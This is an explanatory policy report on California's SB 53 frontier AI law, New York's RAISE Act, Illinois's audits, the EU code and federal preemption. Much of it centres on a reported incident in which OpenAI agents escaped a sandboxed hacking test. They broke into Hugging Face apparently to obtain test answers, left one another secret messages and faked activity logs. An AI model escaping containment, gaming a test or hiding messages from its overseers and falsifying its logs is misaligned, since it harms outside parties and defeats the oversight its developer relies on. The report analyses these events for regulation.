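SB 53 made this a legal dispute, but OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether the safeguards applied. If a court allowed a developer to resolve an ambiguity in its framework through a system card published on the day of release, the developer could narrow a commitment without formally changing the framework. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires developers to adopt a plan of their choice, follow it and not lie about it.

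### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to an environment without internet access. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets.

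Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The intrusion clearly does not fit three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident.

| Category | Does it cover the Hugging Face incident? |
|---|---|
| Compromised weights | No. It requires unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. |
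| Catastrophic harm | No. The damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion. |
| Loss of control | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was killed or injured. |
| Deception | Possibly. It requires no injury, but has several other conditions. |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, assessed whether the incident fit the deception category, using what was public in July. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by evading its restrictions and trying to pass the test with stolen information, but it was not yet known whether the agents had tried to hide this. They thought the hardest condition to meet was that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, since the incident caused no injuries and limited financial harm.

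The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates this exclusion by reporting that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies only to the deception category, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. A developer must report a loss of control if its model escapes from any test and injures someone.

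At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Later that month, an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger than when Snow spoke. The state's conclusion now depends mainly on the condition about catastrophic risk, and a court could plausibly decide that either way. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both, but it also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

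Arnold and Llerena object that the rule makes a developer decide whether a model was deceptive and whether it increased catastrophic risk before the developer knows whether to report, although reports are meant to help answer such questions. They would require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or expose security failures. They would also give officials power to investigate, because SB 53 requires so little detail in a report.

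Almost everything the public learned about the incident came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary statements and investigators OpenAI chose to admit. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem.

### California's response

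Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He served an investigative subpoena at the end of that month and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provisions on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.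 In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

Some of these allegations come close to what SB 53 prohibits, but the older laws have advantages. Bonta does not have to show that a statement concerned *catastrophic* risk, and he can ask the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits. However, he seeks a penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. SB 53 may still have been useful, since a breach of another statute can support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. But in the first major state lawsuit over a frontier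 model's escape, California relied on laws it did not write for AI.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

In September, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires frontier developers to give these organisations or auditors access. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI supported both proposals.

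On 18 September, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for the verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to set up the system for auditors. Newsom also asked the agency for advice on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' labs;
- having outsiders verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
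- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and regularly checking that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control like that of the summer.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the vetoed SB 1047.

The agency's recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and wider incident reporting. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The standards would apply to all AI companies, which is at least consistent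 with Newsom's complaint in 2024 that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. All of this would require legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America.

### Was disclosure the right place to start?

Hardly anyone in this debate still argues that disclosure is enough. The disagreement is about whether California was right to begin with it.

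The case for doing so rests on uncertainty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a dilemma for legislators, since acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, and the report calls it a "critical first step" that should not be the last. It recommends that California improve independent evaluation, ensure the state receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Several contributors, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (now at Anthropic) and Michael Chen (now at Cal OES), have since joined organisations with a stake in the matter.

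Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and the November recommendations are an attempt to update it. There is some sign that frameworks influence what companies do. In August, OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold, and the company paused some internal work until it had stronger controls. It is unknown whether the legal duty had anything to do with the pause.

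So far, though, SB 53 has been a disappointing source of evidence. The Hugging Face incident did more than any published framework to change Californian policy, and the state says nobody had to report it. Officials may have learned a good deal from the confidential summaries that developers send to Cal OES, but the public cannot tell. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

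Critics had predicted this problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had warned that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk, or drop a commitment simply by publishing a new policy. ARI also quoted Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". The group proposed that a federal law include outside verification, minimum standards, emergency powers and an agency able to update the rules. California's November recommendations contain versions of at least three of these.

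Encode and Wiener now regret the loss of SB 1047. Calvin told Mission Local that it would have let work begin on mandatory audits and required companies to take more measures against loss of control. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. In July he still told KQED that SB 53 was strong, so he seems to have become more critical of it as more came out. Members of Congress Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

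No one can know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. An annual audit could easily have missed a weakness in one test environment. A stronger argument for the earlier bill than any claim about prevention is that auditors with a right of access could have asked OpenAI what it knew in May without its permission.

#### The companies change their position

OpenAI reversed its position on 21 August and asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for "potential serious incidents" during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's narrow definition of such incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, but an escape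 that damaged only OpenAI's own systems apparently would not. The state alleges in its complaint that such an escape also happened.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, objected that such rules could protect OpenAI from competition. Smaller developers would find it harder than a large company to pay for the necessary staff, monitoring technology and review committees, he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state requirements. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway. His objection is weak if the new duties apply only to large frontier developers, as most of SB 53's do. It is stronger against the November plan, whose standards would bind every AI company, unless the Legislature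 scales them to the risk.

Anthropic had moved beyond its 2025 proposal before the Hugging Face incident. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for independent evaluation and for governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Developers of the most capable models would also have to test for catastrophic risks and disclose assessments and incidents on an ongoing basis. Anthropic had started with disclosure in 2025 because there were no agreed standards. Anthropic (2026) still calls the evaluation and governance of frontier AI a young discipline, and says it is more confident about some of its proposals than others. Its position therefore seems to have changed more because of the speed of AI progress than because of any new agreement on standards.

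## Have other governments followed, and can Washington override the states?

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law three months before California's did, but the final version of New York's law uses much of SB 53's text. Illinois followed in 2026 and added the yearly audits that California had dropped. The European Union developed similar rules separately. The Trump administration wants to replace the state laws with a single, light national standard, but Congress has not yet agreed on one.

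### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the New York legislature in June 2025. It resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and it prohibited developers from deploying any that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It reports that the act also covered some cheaper models distilled from larger ones, meaning trained on a larger model's output, and attributes that provision to concern about DeepSeek.

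Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's. The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept a few of his provisions. Under New York's procedure for such deals, the governor signs the bill as passed, and legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the agreed changes. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

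The amendments removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalties. They also replaced the training-cost test with SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Davis Polk describes the result as two tiers of developer, with the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, as in California.

The most visible remaining difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, treats this as a separate state standard that conflicts with the federal push for uniformity. A developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

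New York's choice of regulator may matter more in the long run. The amended act gives the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers, broad power to make and enforce rules. California's Legislature kept the equivalent power over SB 53's scope for itself. New York can therefore update its requirements faster, but its rules could diverge from California's.

RAISE has no whistleblower provisions of its own. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity, though New York's general whistleblower law still applies.

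### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Developers must publish a redacted version of each audit report.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the safety framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Even so, Illinois will have audits two years before California would have had them under the July 2025 version of SB 53. The audits assess only compliance with the law, so an auditor may have little to object to if a developer writes a weak framework and follows it.

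Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. CSIS gives a 15-day deadline, but its analysis stops in June, while the sponsor's page describes the signed law. The act also protects employees who raise safety concerns. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

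### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act, a binding law from 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The details of how to do this are mostly in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, three days after Anthropic's proposal.

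Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that don't sign must show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

The safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI of three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between the two thresholds. These figures probably miss models whose developers keep their training compute secret, but they show roughly how much wider the European rules reach. The code also covers risks that no American law on frontier models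 does, such as large-scale manipulation.

Under the code, most information goes to the regulator. A developer gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework, and a report on each model before putting that model on the European market. It publishes only summaries of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSIS lists publishing a safety framework as a duty common to all the regimes it compares, which overstates what Europeans are entitled to read.

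The code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. According to CSIS, companies complained that this went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who led the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on these models through the AI Office. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, but have until August 2027 for models released before then. The Commission could impose fines only from 2 August 2026, and it fines developers for breaking the AI Act, not the code.

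### How the rules compare

| | Anthropic's framework | SB 53 | RAISE, final form | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Largest developers; examples are $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Models above 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | As SB 53 | Frontier developers; fullest duties for large ones | Models above 10^25 operations, or by designation |
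| **Main public documents** | Safety framework, system card | Safety framework, transparency report | Safety framework, transparency report | Safety framework, redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
| **Incident deadline** | None | 15 days; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
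| **Outside assessment** | Optional | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit from 2028 | Required, with exceptions |
| **Whistleblowers** | Existing law, through a ban on false statements | New protection for covered employees | No new protection | New protection for employees | EU whistleblowing directive |
| **Maximum penalty** | No amount given | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

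SB 53 requires more of developers than Anthropic's framework did. It adds incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, new whistleblower rules and specific penalties. Developers must also explain how they protect model weights. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's framework had no security measures.

However, Anthropic's examples of who must comply would include a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing, while SB 53 would treat it like a small startup. This is a weakness of a revenue test, because such a laboratory may be close to the frontier.

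The incident deadlines are hard to compare because the rules cover different events. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the EU list much better than SB 53's four categories, although it is less clear how European law applies to a model still in testing.

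Penalties differ most. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

CSIS argues that the rules developed together between 2023 and 2025, with many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups involved in each. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California working group's report and was a vice-chair of the European working group on transparency. The similarities between the rules do not mean that other governments simply copied California. New York is the clearest case of direct borrowing.

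### The campaign against state AI laws

After the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium from the 2025 budget bill, Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn but failed again.

President Trump instead issued an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also threatens to restrict some federal funding to states with "onerous" AI laws and requires the Commerce Department to identify such laws by 11 March 2026.

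The Attorney General set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. Its main job is to sue states over their AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says this appears to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

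Unlike SB 53, Colorado's law deals with algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that it was the only state law Trump's order singled out. The Justice Department objected that the law would force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias. Neither objection applies to a law about publishing safety frameworks. The federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law.

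### Why the order does not displace SB 53

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties and laws passed by Congress override conflicting state law. A federal agency's regulations can also do so if Congress gave the agency the power to make them. Trump's order is none of these, so California can still enforce SB 53 and developers must still comply.

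The Task Force therefore has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the Colorado case may be the start of an effort to do in court what failed in Congress. The most likely argument against SB 53 is the one Andreessen Horowitz made in 2025, that such laws burden interstate commerce. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork sales, even though producers in other states bore most of the cost. That precedent makes a suit against SB 53 harder to win, but the justices disagreed about how to weigh such burdens, and a court might treat software differently.

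SB 53 itself has two provisions for federal rules. Section 22757.13(h) to (j) concerns incident reports and works as follows:

1. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to California's and it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal rule need not require any report to California.
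2. A developer may then tell Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal rule instead.
3. While the developer follows that rule, California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting section. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53.
4. Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

This spares developers from reporting the same incident twice, but they must still publish safety frameworks and transparency reports under California law. Under the other provision, section 5(e), SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The Supremacy Clause would have that effect anyway, but the wording makes clear that the rest of SB 53 should survive if Congress displaces only part of it.

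### The bills in Congress

By the spring of 2026 the administration was less relaxed about frontier models. CSIS traces the change to April, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered mandatory review before release but settled for a voluntary scheme in June. That month it also used export controls to block anyone who was not a US citizen from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

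Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In an explanatory document, Trahan (2026) said it would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, which had about $15 million.

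Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In its commentary, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

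The sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill ties coverage to spending on AI research and development, which would reach the well-funded laboratories that a revenue test misses. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a statement from Trahan's office carried by Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed this version.

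The bill would displace state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to the forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws. The essay also points out a serious drafting problem. If a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, perhaps as a violation of free speech, nothing in the bill would end the preemption, so developers could be free of both state and federal requirements. One sentence making the preemption depend on the federal duties would prevent this.

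SB 53's whistleblower provisions would probably survive because they fall outside those three functions. The FRONTIER Act has none of its own, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises that omission. California employees would still have some protection, since section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code also covers reports of federal violations, but employees elsewhere might have less.

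The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By the end of that month, talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

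### One standard or several?

The administration mainly argues that different rules in each state make compliance difficult, particularly for startups. The Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which created the group, quotes Trump's warning of "50 different regulatory regimes". This is an exaggeration for frontier AI law, because only three states have such laws, the texts are similar, and startups are exempt from the most demanding duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) even calls the three laws essentially a national framework.

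A better argument for a federal law is that federal agencies have expertise a state emergency office is unlikely to match. They have classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and CAISI already has agreements to test models from five large developers before release. Another is that the state laws could diverge as New York writes regulations, Illinois begins audits and California considers its own independent testing. A developer might eventually need separate auditors to check much the same work in each state.

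The case for state action is that there is still no federal law to defer to. Hochul said when she signed the RAISE Act that the federal government "lags behind", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. CSIS adds that states are useful test beds, since Congress can see which rules pass and how they work before it adopts any. The states' approach also has support from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, whose *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

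If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with the drafting problem fixed, Californians would probably lose little of what SB 53 now provides, and they would gain mandatory audits. The bigger drawback is that the state would have less freedom to respond to the next incident. Much of California's November plan, including wider incident reporting and independent testing, is in areas the bill would reserve for Washington. A federal minimum that allowed stricter state rules would avoid this but would not give the companies the single standard they want.
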